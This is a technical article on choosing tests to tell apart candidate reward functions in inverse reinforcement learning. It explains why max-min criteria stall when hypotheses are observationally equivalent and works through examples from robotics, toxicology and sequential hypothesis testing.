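# Observationally equivalent reward functions and stalled tests between goal hypotheses

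## Background: choosing tests that tell goal hypotheses apart

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a robot or a trained computer program. The investigator expresses each possible goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and looks for the one that best explains the behaviour. Often several reward functions explain it equally well.

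An investigator who can choose the settings in which the agent acts has an advantage over one who only watches, because two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one setting may produce different behaviour in another. If two candidates predict the same behaviour in every available setting, one common rule for choosing tests gives every test a score of zero, and the investigator has no basis for preferring one test to another.

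The problem arises in both language-model auditing and robotics. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers the objectives of large language models. It treats the prompt as the situation and the model's completion as the action, and compares completions from a baseline model with those from a version trained to be less toxic. Because many reward functions fit the same completions, it keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a ground rover that pursues one of three others. The investigator steers those three and must work out which one the pursuer is following. Ward and colleagues choose the steering that makes the pursuer's predicted paths under the three hypotheses as different as possible, and the probabilities of the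 hypotheses converge faster than under random steering.

### The task

The investigator starts with a finite list of candidate reward functions, numbered 1 to n, and assumes that one of them describes the agent. The investigator also has a set of environments, each consisting of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the agent's possible starting states. An environment does not include the reward, which is unknown.

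A test is one environment or query put to the agent, and the behaviour the investigator records. The test class is the set of tests the investigator can run. Cost, safety and access limit this set. Researchers in a laboratory may be able to build any room they like for a small robot, while an outside auditor of a language model may only be able to send prompts.

Suppose engineers have trained a robot to leave a room by the green door, and the green door was on the left in every training room. One hypothesis is that the robot pursues green doors, and another is that it pursues doors on the left. Observing the robot in more rooms where the green door is on the left cannot show which hypothesis is correct, but a single trial in a room with the green door on the right may be enough.

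### From a reward function to predicted behaviour

To compare hypotheses, the investigator has to turn each reward function into a prediction. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an environment (a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states) together with a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

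A step takes the agent from state s, through action a, to a next state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. A trajectory is a sequence of such steps. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ sets how quickly a reward's weight falls with delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts about 35% as much as the same reward received immediately.

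A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return. Several policies can be optimal, because two actions can be equally good, so an investigator who assumes that an agent chooses optimally must also assume how the agent breaks ties. One convention is that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability.

Real agents make mistakes, so investigators often assume noisy choice instead. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, and V(s) for the highest value of Q available in that state. The difference Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with probability

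π(a | s) = exp(β Adv(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Adv(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The number β, which is greater than zero, is the inverse temperature. It measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Take a state with two actions, one of which is worse than the other by one unit of return. At β = 1 the agent picks the better action about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95% of the time. As β approaches zero the choice becomes a coin toss, and as β grows the policy approaches optimal choice.

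Optimal choice and Boltzmann choice are behavioural models, which are assumed rules for turning a reward function into behaviour. Every prediction in a test depends on both the behavioural model and the reward function, so two candidate reward functions can predict the same behaviour under one model and different behaviour under another.

### Separation and the two criteria

D(e; i, j) denotes the separation of hypotheses i and j in test e, a non-negative number that measures how different their predicted behaviours are. It is zero when the predictions are identical. One simple way to calculate it, among many, is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities of any one event under the two hypotheses. This distance has a maximum of 1, reached when the predictions have no outcome in common. For the pursuing rover, Ward and colleagues take the squared gap between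 two predicted average paths and divide it, in effect, by the predicted noise, so a given gap counts for more when the rover's motion is more predictable.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observed behaviour's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the behaviour was equally probable under both, the ratio is one and the odds stay the same, so a test can help choose between the hypotheses only if it separates them.

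With two hypotheses, the investigator can run the test with the largest separation. With three or more, each test has a separation for every pair, and the investigator needs a way to combine these separations into one score.

The max-min criterion takes the pair that the test separates least, and chooses the test for which this smallest separation is largest:

choose e to maximise the minimum of D(e; i, j) over all pairs i < j.

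This criterion protects against a test that leaves some pair of hypotheses almost impossible to tell apart. Ward and colleagues use it to steer their rovers.

The averaged criterion takes the mean over pairs:

choose e to maximise Σ w(i, j) D(e; i, j), summed over all pairs i < j,

where the weights w(i, j) are non-negative and add up to one. They may be equal, or they may reflect how probable the investigator thinks each hypothesis is. This criterion protects against letting one difficult or unimportant pair decide the choice of test.

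The two criteria can disagree. The table gives invented separations for three hypotheses in two tests.

| Test | D(e; 1, 2) | D(e; 1, 3) | D(e; 2, 3) | Smallest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The max-min criterion selects test B, and the averaged criterion with equal weights selects test A. Test A is very good at showing whether hypothesis 1 is true but poor at deciding between hypotheses 2 and 3. An investigator who already doubts hypothesis 1 might give the pair (2, 3) a weight of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each. Test A then scores 0.26 and test B still scores 0.40, so the averaged criterion also selects B.

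### Where the criteria come from

Both criteria come from statistical work on planning experiments to decide between competing models. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, credit early work to Hunter and Reiner, Box and Hill, and Stigler. In 1975 Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov published two papers that shaped much of what followed. The first, *The design of experiments for discriminating between two rival models*, fixes one model and its parameters, then adjusts the rival's parameters to fit the fixed model as closely as possible. The best experiment makes the remaining squared difference as large as possible. Statisticians call this T-optimality. Dette and Titoff give the example of a cubic curve, 1 + x + x³, and a rival straight line, for x between −1 and 1. The closest line is never more than 0.25 away from the curve, and it is exactly that far away only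 at −1, −½, ½ and 1. An optimal experiment takes all its measurements at those four points.

The second paper, *Optimal design: Experiments for discriminating between several models*, extends the method to several rivals. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, describe its score for an experiment as the smallest T-optimality value over all the rivals. This is a max-min criterion, but it covers only the pairs that include the fixed model. Braess and Dette (2013), in *Optimal Discriminating Designs for Several Competing Regression Models*, object that there is often no good reason to fix one model in advance. Their example is four curves for patients' response to a drug dose, none of which is a special case of all the others. They instead use the averaged criterion, maximising a weighted sum over pairs of models.

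Two recent papers develop these methods further. In *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026) work with cells that produce an electric current in response to light. They compute the light signal for which two models' predictions of the current differ most, apply it to the cells, refit both models to the result and repeat. In *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability*, Fotias (2026) allows the experiment to end with a list of explanations that haven't been ruled out, and chooses the experiment expected to leave the shortest list, subject to a limit on the probability of ruling out the true explanation.

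### Dollars and cents

A search for the test that separates the candidate models most can succeed only if some test separates them. Pagnier and colleagues therefore require that the models be distinguishable from each other, but they do not require this of parameter values within one model. If two sets of values give the same output for every input, they treat them as members of one class, and it makes no difference which the algorithm uses.

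The corresponding relation for reward functions is observational equivalence, which holds between two reward functions if they predict the same observations in every test of a stated test class, under a stated behavioural model. Both qualifications are necessary because a new kind of test, or a different assumption about how the agent chooses, may separate the two functions. An equivalence class is a set of reward functions that are all observationally equivalent to one another. If the class has more than one member, the reward function is only partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data from these tests can narrow it only to a set.

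The simplest case is a change of units. Suppose an agent earns money by taking jobs. Its reward is the number of dollars it earns under candidate 1 and the number of cents under candidate 2. Every return is 100 times as large under candidate 2, so the two candidates rank all policies in the same order. If the agent chooses optimally, with the same discount factor in both cases, both candidates predict the same behaviour whatever jobs and wages the investigator offers, so D(e; 1, 2) is zero for every test e.

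The assumption of optimal choice matters here. Suppose instead that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, that the investigator knows β is 1, and that the agent must choose between two jobs, one of which pays a dollar less. Under candidate 1, which measures reward in dollars, the agent takes the worse job about 27% of the time. Under candidate 2, which measures it in cents, the shortfall is 100 units and the agent practically never takes that job. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β determines the reward function up to two kinds of change, neither of which is a change of units. If the investigator does not know β, the ambiguity returns, because dollars with β = 1 and cents with β = 0.01 give every action the same probability.

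Several changes to a reward function can leave behaviour unchanged. One is a change of units. Another is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. To recognise equivalent candidates despite such changes, an investigator can compute a canonical form, a standard representative that is the same for equivalent reward functions. For dollars and cents, dividing every reward by the largest one is enough. Payments of 5 and 20 dollars become 0.25 and 1, and so do payments of 500 and 2,000 cents.

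Candidate 3 is that the agent tries to work as few hours as possible. Offering the agent a well-paid job with long hours would separate this candidate from the other two. But the max-min criterion gives that test a score of zero, because the score is the separation between the two candidates the test separates least, which are dollars and cents. Every other test also scores zero, which creates a stall, where the criterion gives no reason to choose one test over another.

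## How one equivalent pair sets the max-min criterion to zero

Suppose candidates 1 and 2 are observationally equivalent, as dollars and cents are, so that D(e; 1, 2) = 0 for every test e in the test class. Write S(e) for the max-min score of test e. It cannot be negative, because no separation is, and it cannot be larger than D(e; 1, 2), because the pair (1, 2) is one of those over which the investigator takes the minimum. So

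0 ≤ S(e) ≤ D(e; 1, 2) = 0 for every e.

Every test scores zero, so every test maximises the criterion. Adding candidates does not change this. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and if one pair is equivalent, the separations of the other 44 have no effect on the score.

Optimisation software will still return a test when every test scores zero. A program that works through a list and keeps the best test so far returns the first one. A search that moves only when the score improves stays at its starting point. If the investigator has added a second term to the score, such as the cost of the test, that term alone determines the choice, and the program returns the cheapest test even if it cannot tell any of the candidates apart. The only warning is that the best score is zero, which can also have other causes, for example when each test fails to separate a different pair.

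### Combining tests

Combining several tests does not separate an equivalent pair. One way to combine them is to draw test e with probability p(e) and record both the test and the behaviour. Under the total variation distance, this mixture separates candidates i and j by the sum of p(e) D(e; i, j) over all tests. For candidates 1 and 2, every term in the sum is zero.

Another way is to repeat the same test. If the responses are independent, the probability of a series of responses is the product of their individual probabilities. Each of these probabilities is the same under candidates 1 and 2, so the product is too. Harman and Müller (2018), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets*, find the same pattern for regression models. Their score is a distance between the predictions of two models. Repeating an experiment s times multiplies the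 square of the score by s, so a score of zero stays at zero.

The investigator can also adapt, using the results so far to choose the next test. Let eₜ be the test in round t and bₜ the behaviour that follows. Under hypothesis h, the probability of the whole record is the product over all rounds of

P(choosing eₜ | record so far) × P(bₜ | eₜ, h).

The first factor does not depend on h, because the investigator chooses without knowing which hypothesis is true. The second factor is the same for candidates 1 and 2. The whole record is therefore equally probable under both, and even a thousand tests leave the odds between them unchanged. This argument assumes that earlier tests do not affect how the agent behaves in later ones. If they do, the investigator should treat the whole sequence as a single test and check whether the two candidates are equivalent in that larger test class.

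The averaged criterion does not stall, because the equivalent pair adds w(1, 2) × 0 to the score of every test and so does not affect the ranking. Any test that separates another pair with a positive weight has a positive score. The best of these tests cannot distinguish dollars from cents, but it can show whether the agent is maximising its pay or minimising its hours.

### Ward and colleagues' steering method

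Ward and colleagues apply the max-min criterion to hypotheses about an agent's objective, and their equations show where the zero would enter a working algorithm. They study a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. The leader is the investigator, the follower is the agent whose objective is unknown, and each player's action is a path through space.

The follower tries to stay close to a target that depends on the leader's path, using little effort. Three matrices describe its objective. M determines the target, Q sets the penalty for being away from it, and R sets the penalty for effort. A hypothesis is one triple (Q, R, M), and the leader has a finite list of them. The follower's control inputs are noisy. They follow a normal distribution centred on the inputs that would minimise its total penalty, and deviations that increase the penalty more are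 less likely. This is the continuous counterpart of Boltzmann choice with a known inverse temperature.

Each hypothesis i predicts a normal distribution for the follower's state at each time step t, with mean ξᵢ(t) and covariance matrix Λᵢ(t). Ward and colleagues measure the separation of two hypotheses as

D(i, j) = Σₜ (ξᵢ(t) − ξⱼ(t))ᵀ (Λᵢ(t)⁻¹ + Λⱼ(t)⁻¹) (ξᵢ(t) − ξⱼ(t)).

They derive this from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the data when the first is true. They add the divergences in both directions and double the sum. They then drop the terms that contain only covariances, because the leader's path affects the follower's mean path but not its covariance, so these terms are the same whatever the leader does.

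The leader then looks for the inputs that make the smallest D(i, j) as large as possible. A minimum over pairs is awkward to maximise directly, so Ward and colleagues rewrite it. The smallest number in a list equals the total of the list minus the largest total you can get by leaving one number out. For 2, 5 and 7, this gives 14 − 12 = 2. Each D(i, j) is a convex function of the leader's inputs, so the rewritten problem is a difference-of-convex program, in which the objective is one convex function minus another. They solve it with the convex-concave procedure, which replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current guess, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. The procedure converges to a stationary point, which may be only a local optimum.

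Ward and colleagues test the method in two simulated games with three hypotheses each:

- In the pursuit game, which is the rover chase from the background section, the leader's three rovers can move at up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction.
- In the driving game, an assistant suggests a path along an L-shaped road 1.3 metres wide. One type of driver follows the suggestion exactly. The second scales it down by 5% in one direction and 15% in the other, and the third scales it up by the same percentages.

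In both games the leader starts with a probability of one third for each hypothesis. Every two seconds it re-solves the optimisation problem, applies only the first step of the solution, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Ward and colleagues ran 100 simulations and compared the results with a leader that follows randomly sampled paths. In the pursuit game, the optimised inputs brought the probabilities orders of magnitude closer to the truth, because the three rovers drove off in different directions. In the driving game, the optimised inputs gave a significant advantage only after the first six seconds. Ward and colleagues attribute this to the road boundaries and to the leader having fewer dimensions in which to act.

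Neither game has an equivalent pair. The candidates in each game share Q and R and differ only in M, and the leader can find a path on which the three targets move apart. But the method accepts any list of triples. Suppose a list contains both (Q, R, M) and (10Q, 10R, M). These describe two followers with the same target, but the second weights both distance and effort ten times as heavily. The factor of ten cancels in the equations for the mean path, so the two mean paths coincide whatever the leader does, and D is zero for this pair.

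The convex-concave procedure then cannot improve the distance term. Leaving out the pair with zero distance doesn't change the total, so the largest total with one pair left out equals the full total, and the two convex functions are identical. A convex function is never below its tangent and touches it at the current guess, so the current guess already solves the problem and the leader's program would return the path it started from. The published objective also penalises abrupt changes in the leader's inputs. With the distance term at zero, only this penalty remains, and the program would move towards steady inputs whether or not they help distinguish the hypotheses. Ward and colleagues expect the optimised path to make every pair of hypotheses easy to distinguish, which requires that some path separates every pair.

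### A one-step example

A smaller game makes the arithmetic easy to check. The game and its numbers are invented, and do not come from Ward and colleagues. A follower stands at position 0 on a line. The leader places a marker at position m, anywhere from 0 to 2. The follower moves once, by a distance u, which puts it at x = u, and pays

q(x − m)²/2 + r u²/2.

The first term penalizes ending up away from the marker, and the second penalizes moving. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives q(u − m) + r u = 0, so the optimal move is u = qm/(q + r). There are three candidates for (q, r).

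| Candidate | q | r | Cheapest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5m |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.5m |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.2m |

If we measure the separation between two candidates as the squared difference between their predicted moves, it is 0 for candidates 1 and 2 and (0.5m − 0.2m)² = 0.09m² for each of the other two pairs. The smallest of the three is 0 for every m, so a marker at the follower's feet scores as highly on the max-min criterion as one at the far end of the line. With the marker at 0, however, all three candidates predict that the follower stays where it is, so the test can't distinguish between any of them.

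If the leader removes candidate 2 from the list, the only remaining separation is 0.09m². This increases with m, so the best position is the furthest allowed, m = 2, with a score of 0.36. The averaged criterion gives the same position with all three candidates on the list. With equal weights, its score is (0 + 0.09m² + 0.09m²)/3 = 0.06m², or 0.24 at m = 2.

### When the noise can separate the pair

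Whether candidates 1 and 2 are equivalent depends on the behavioural model. If the follower always makes the optimal move, they are equivalent, and no marker position can distinguish them. But the follower that Ward and colleagues describe is noisy, and the amount of noise depends on its reward function. In the one-step game, their formula gives the move a variance of 1/(q + r), which is 0.5 for candidate 1, 0.05 for candidate 2 and 0.2 for candidate 3. Candidates 1 and 2 predict the same average move, but the moves vary much more under candidate 1.

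A leader who records individual moves can therefore tell these candidates apart. Suppose the marker is at 2, both candidates predict an average move of 1, and the follower moves 1.8. A deviation of 0.8 is unremarkable under candidate 1 but very unlikely under candidate 2, so this one move multiplies the odds in favour of candidate 1 by about 100. If candidate 2 is true, the evidence builds more slowly, because small deviations are possible under both candidates. It takes about seven moves on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of candidate 2.

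The criterion is still zero, because the distance that Ward and colleagues use includes only differences between means. The next table gives their distance for the one-step game, and then the same distance with the variance terms put back.

| Pair | Distance based on means | With variance terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63m² | 0.90 + 0.63m² |
| 2 and 3 | 2.25m² | 2.25 + 2.25m² |
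| Smallest | 0 | 0.90 + 0.63m² |

Including the variance terms removes the stall. The smallest separation is now between candidates 1 and 3, and it grows with m. The leader should place the marker at 2, where the score is 3.42.

Ward and colleagues are right that the leader cannot influence the variance terms. Removing them is safe with two hypotheses or under the averaged criterion, because this subtracts the same constant from every test's score and does not change which test is best. With three or more hypotheses and a minimum over pairs, removing them is not safe, because each pair has a different constant and the removal can change which pair has the smallest score. It makes no difference in their own two games, because candidates that share Q and R also share covariances, so the removed terms are zero.

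An investigator whose criterion is zero should therefore check the full predicted distributions before deciding that two candidates are equivalent. The check may still confirm that they are. The leader cannot use the difference in scatter to separate candidate 1 from candidate 2 if it records only averages over many moves or does not know how noisy the follower is.

### Dividing by the best attainable separation

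Some pairs of hypotheses are harder to separate than others, and under the plain max-min criterion the hardest pair dominates the choice of test. Statisticians often standardise to correct for this, dividing each pair's separation by the largest separation that any test achieves for that pair. They call the result an efficiency. The criterion then maximises the smallest efficiency.

Dette, Pepelyshev and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies*, use this criterion to choose doses for animal experiments. Their most general model gives the average response to a dose t as

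a(c − (c − 1) exp(−b tᵈ)),

where a is the response without any of the substance, b controls how fast the response falls as the dose rises, c is the fraction of the response that remains at very high doses, and d changes the shape of the curve. Simpler models fix c at 0, d at 1, or both. The investigator wants to know which of these simplifications is correct, which leads to four comparisons between a larger and a smaller model. The measure of separation is the precision with which the experiment estimates the extra parameter of the larger model. An efficiency of 0.5 means that the experiment needs twice as many observations as the best experiment for that comparison.

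The resulting designs use four doses. For b = 1, with the highest dose scaled to 1, the doses are 0, 0.16, 0.507 and 1, and the four efficiencies are 71.4%, 71.4%, 71.4% and 79.3%. Over all the values of b that Dette and colleagues tabulate, the efficiencies are between 68% and 87% (the paper's text gives 68–85%). They also simulated an experiment on 60 rats and compared their design with one from an earlier study, which had put six rats at each of ten doses. Their design gave less variable estimates of the extra parameters in 23 of the 24 comparisons and practically the same variability in the other.

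An equivalent pair instead leaves this criterion undefined, because the largest separation that any test achieves for the pair is zero and the efficiency is therefore 0/0. In the toxicology models this happens at b = 0. The response is then a at every dose, whatever c and d are, so no choice of doses can reveal c or d. Dette and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that b is positive and considering only experiments that can estimate all the parameters.

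A related criterion has the same gap. In *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013) consider a range of parameter values for one of two rival models and divide the separation at each value by the best attainable there. One of their examples compares the curve θ₁x/(θ₂ + x) with the same curve plus a constant. When the constant is zero, the models coincide and the best attainable separation is zero, so the ratio is undefined. They tabulate designs for the nonzero constants −2, −1, −½, ½, 1 and 2. The paper's Bayesian criterion averages the separations without dividing them, so it is still defined if the range includes zero.

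In code, 0/0 may not cause an error. Some programming languages ignore an undefined value when they take a minimum, and others return an undefined minimum. Rounding can also turn both zeros into tiny numbers whose ratio can be anything, so the program may report an efficiency of 60% for a pair that no test can separate.

Almost equivalent pairs are a more common problem, because the ratio doesn't show how weak the best test is. When b is small, the effect of d on the response is proportional to b. Reducing b from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the number of observations needed to detect a given change in d by about 100, but hardly changes the efficiency, because the best experiment weakens by the same factor. The investigator should check the denominators before dividing. In the one-step game with separations based on the cheapest moves, they are 0, 0.36 and 0.36, and the zero identifies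 the equivalent pair.

### Candidates with unknown parameters

So far each candidate has made one definite prediction. Often, though, a candidate has unknown parameters and so makes a family of predictions, and two families can overlap even if their typical predictions differ. Harman and Müller define the separation of two families as the smallest distance between a prediction from one and a prediction from the other, using linear approximations of both models. They let each parameter vary within r standard errors of its estimate. As r increases, the families grow and the separation shrinks. For some pairs, there is a value of r beyond which the score is "constantly 0 for all designs".

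One of Harman and Müller's examples concerns two theories of how a drug slows down an enzyme. The score reaches zero for every design at r ≈ 64.02, which is the estimated maximum reaction speed under the first theory (7.298) divided by its standard error (0.114). At that point the range of allowed speeds extends down to zero, so both theories can predict no reaction at all. The limit is the same for any number of observations. They designed their experiments with r between 1 and 15, and in simulations with six observations these designs identified the correct theory about 95–98% of the time. This kind of stall comes from allowing implausible parameter values, and narrower ranges remove it.

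When the reward function itself has continuous parameters, there is no list of pairs to compare. Investigators then usually work with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted behaviour is to small changes in the parameters. For a parameter vector θ and a test e it is

F(e, θ) = E[g gᵀ], where g is the gradient of log P(behaviour | e, θ) with respect to θ.

If θ changes by a small amount ε in the direction v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ε² vᵀF v, so vᵀF v measures how far apart neighbouring hypotheses are in that direction.

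Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, use this matrix to choose a leader's actions when the follower's cost function has unknown parameters. They consider three criteria:

- the smallest eigenvalue of F, which is the information about the direction that the test reveals least about
- the determinant of F, which is the product of the eigenvalues
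- the trace of F, which is their sum.

The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the max-min criterion and the trace to the averaged criterion. Suppose that moving the parameters in some direction v leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in every test. The gradient g then has no component along v, so F v = 0 for every test. The matrix F is therefore singular (it has no inverse). Its smallest eigenvalue and determinant are zero whatever the leader does, so the criteria based on them stall. Adding up the matrices from many tests does not help, because each gives zero for the same direction. If a matrix is singular only because there were too few different tests, further tests can repair it.

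The one-step game shows this when q and r are treated as continuous unknowns. Assume first that the follower's move has a known variance of 1, regardless of its costs. At q = r = 1, the eigenvalues of F are 0 and m²/8. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which q and r increase together, which is the change from candidate 1 to candidate 2. The smallest eigenvalue and the determinant are therefore zero for every m. The trace is m²/8, so a leader maximizing it would still choose the furthest marker, m = 2.

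The trace of F can be positive even when the leader cannot estimate both parameters. Chen and colleagues call the trace criterion A-optimality and describe it as equivalent to minimising the total variance of the estimates. In most textbooks, A-optimality means minimising the trace of the inverse of F, but here F has no inverse. With enough data, the leader can estimate the ratio of q to r to any precision, but no amount of data will determine their size.

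If the variance is 1/(q + r) instead, as for the noisy follower, the eigenvalues are 1/4 and m²/4, so the matrix is singular only when m is zero. But the smallest eigenvalue is 1/4 for every m from 1 to 2, so this criterion stalls at a nonzero value and still cannot choose between those positions. The leader learns the overall size of the costs from the scatter of the moves, which the position of the marker does not affect. The determinant, m²/16, grows with m over this range and so favours m = 2.

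Chen and colleagues rule out the singular case by assuming that different parameter values predict different responses to every action the leader can take. This is stricter than necessary, because two values are not equivalent if even one action separates them. Their result on the accuracy of the estimates also requires that F has no zero eigenvalue at the leader's best action. In their simulations, the leader knows how noisy the follower is and all but three parameters of the follower's cost function. In 50 runs of 20 rounds each, all three criteria gave less variable estimates than random actions did.

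Someone adapting the method can easily lose these assumptions. In the model Chen and colleagues use, the probability of a response depends on the follower's cost function and rationality coefficient (the inverse temperature) only through their product. If the leader had to estimate both the whole cost function and the coefficient, doubling one and halving the other would leave every prediction the same. The matrix would then be singular for every action, and two of the three criteria would be zero from the first round.

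## Telling equivalence from other causes of a zero score

If every test scores zero on the max-min criterion, every test leaves at least one pair of candidates unseparated. All the tests may fail on the same pair, as they do with dollars and cents, or different tests may fail on different pairs. The score doesn't distinguish these cases because it records only the smallest separation, not the pair it came from. No choice of tests from the class will separate an equivalent pair, but if different tests fail on different pairs, an investigator can run several of them.

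### The matrix of pairwise maxima

To find out which case applies, the investigator can take each pair separately and compute

Dmax(i, j) = the largest value of D(e; i, j) over all tests e in the test class.

The results form a square matrix with one row and one column per candidate. Ten candidates require 45 searches, one for each pair.

The max-min criterion takes the minimum over pairs first and then the maximum over tests. The matrix reverses that order, which matters because

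max over e of [min over pairs of D(e; i, j)] ≤ min over pairs of Dmax(i, j).

If any off-diagonal entry of the matrix is zero, the max-min score is zero, but the score can also be zero when every off-diagonal entry is nonzero.

If D is zero only for identical predictions, a zero entry means that the two candidates are observationally equivalent. If candidate 1 matches candidate 2 in every test, and candidate 2 matches candidate 3, then candidate 1 also matches candidate 3. When equivalent candidates are listed next to each other, the zeros therefore form square blocks, one for each equivalence class. If Dmax(1, 2) and Dmax(2, 3) are zero but Dmax(1, 3) is not, either the calculation is wrong or one of the candidates makes no definite prediction.

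### When no single test separates every pair

If the matrix has no zeros off the diagonal and every test still scores zero, the usual explanation is that each pair has a test that separates it, but no single test separates every pair.

With a third hypothesis added, the robot that learned to leave rooms by the green door may be pursuing green doors (candidate 1), pursuing doors on the left (candidate 2), or going to the nearest door (candidate 3). In room A, the green door is on the right, and a red door on the left is nearer. Candidate 1 predicts that the robot goes right, and the other two predict left. In room B, the green door is on the left, and a red door on the right is nearer. Candidate 3 predicts right, and the other two predict left.

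| Test | D(e; 1, 2) | D(e; 1, 3) | D(e; 2, 3) | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each room alone scores zero, although every off-diagonal entry of the matrix is 1. If the investigator draws room A with probability p and room B otherwise, the three separations are p, 1 and 1 − p. The score is the smallest of these, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at p = ½. If the investigator instead runs both rooms as one test, the candidates predict right-left, left-left and left-right, and the score is 1.

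The same reasoning works for any finite list of candidates. The investigator picks the best test for each pair and draws from these tests with equal probability. If there are T of them, the mixture separates each pair by at least Dmax(i, j)/T. So some mixture has a positive score exactly when the matrix has no zeros off the diagonal. A linear program finds the best mixture by choosing the probabilities p(e) and a number t to maximise t, subject to Σ p(e) D(e; i, j) ≥ t for every pair.

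This kind of stall is unavoidable when a test has too few possible outcomes. A trial in a room with two doors has two outcomes, so it cannot tell all three candidates apart if each makes a definite prediction. With k possible responses per test, separating n such candidates takes at least log n / log k tests, so ten candidates require at least four yes-or-no questions. A richer test can also resolve the stall. In a room with three doors, where one is green, another is furthest to the left and the third is nearest, a single trial separates all three candidates.

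### Chernoff's designs and the positivity assumption

Statisticians have studied how to choose among such tests since Herman Chernoff's 1959 work on the sequential design of experiments. The investigator runs an experiment, looks at the result, and then either runs another or stops and names a hypothesis. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) describes Chernoff's rule as finding the most likely hypothesis so far and picking the experiment that best distinguishes it from the alternatives.

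Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, state the rule for a finite list of hypotheses. Write KL(e; i, j) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of i and j in test e. If hypothesis i is in the lead, the investigator draws the next test from the mixture q that solves

dᵢ = max over q of [min over j ≠ i of Σₑ q(e) KL(e; i, j)].

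This is a max-min criterion over mixtures, but it covers only the pairs that contain the leading hypothesis. The investigator stops when the data are at least 1/c times as probable under the leader as under the runner-up, where c is a small number fixed in advance. When i is true, the expected number of tests is about log(1/α)/dᵢ for small α, where α is the error probability the investigator will tolerate. Nitinawarat and colleagues prove that no other plan does better to first order.

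If we assume a little noise in the robot example, the divergences are finite. The rule then uses room A when candidate 1 leads, room B when candidate 3 leads, and a mixture of the two rooms when candidate 2 leads.

An example from Nitinawarat and colleagues shows how much an investigator can gain by adapting. An event occurs at one of three locations, each with its own sensor, and the investigator can read one sensor at a time. A sensor shows 1 with probability ε if the event is at its location and with probability 1 − ε otherwise. Each sensor distinguishes its own location from the other two but not those two from each other, so every sensor scores zero on the max-min criterion.

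With ε = 0.1 and a number of readings fixed in advance, the best schedule that ignores the results uses the three sensors equally. Its error probability falls roughly as exp(−0.34n) after n readings. If the investigator always reads the sensor at the currently most likely location, it falls at least as fast as exp(−0.445n). Ignoring constant factors, an error probability of one in a million takes about 41 readings on the fixed schedule and about 31 with adaptation. An investigator who can also stop early needs about eight on average, because dᵢ is (1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.76. (The paper prints a smaller value for this quantity, 0.51 at ε = 0.1, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

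Chernoff's original guarantee depends on a positivity assumption, which Nitinawarat and colleagues write as KL(e; i, j) > 0 for every test e and every pair i ≠ j. In words, every test must separate every pair. This is the strongest of three conditions that are easy to confuse:

- Every test separates every pair. This is positivity.
- At least one test separates every pair. The max-min criterion over single tests then has a positive maximum.
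- For every pair, at least one test separates it. The matrix of pairwise maxima then has no zeros off the diagonal.

The two rooms and the three sensors meet only the last condition. Naghshvar and Javidi call positivity very restrictive and point out that an ordinary search violates it, because inspecting location 3 cannot discriminate between locations 1 and 2. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2021) also allows a single action to leave many pairs of hypotheses indistinguishable.

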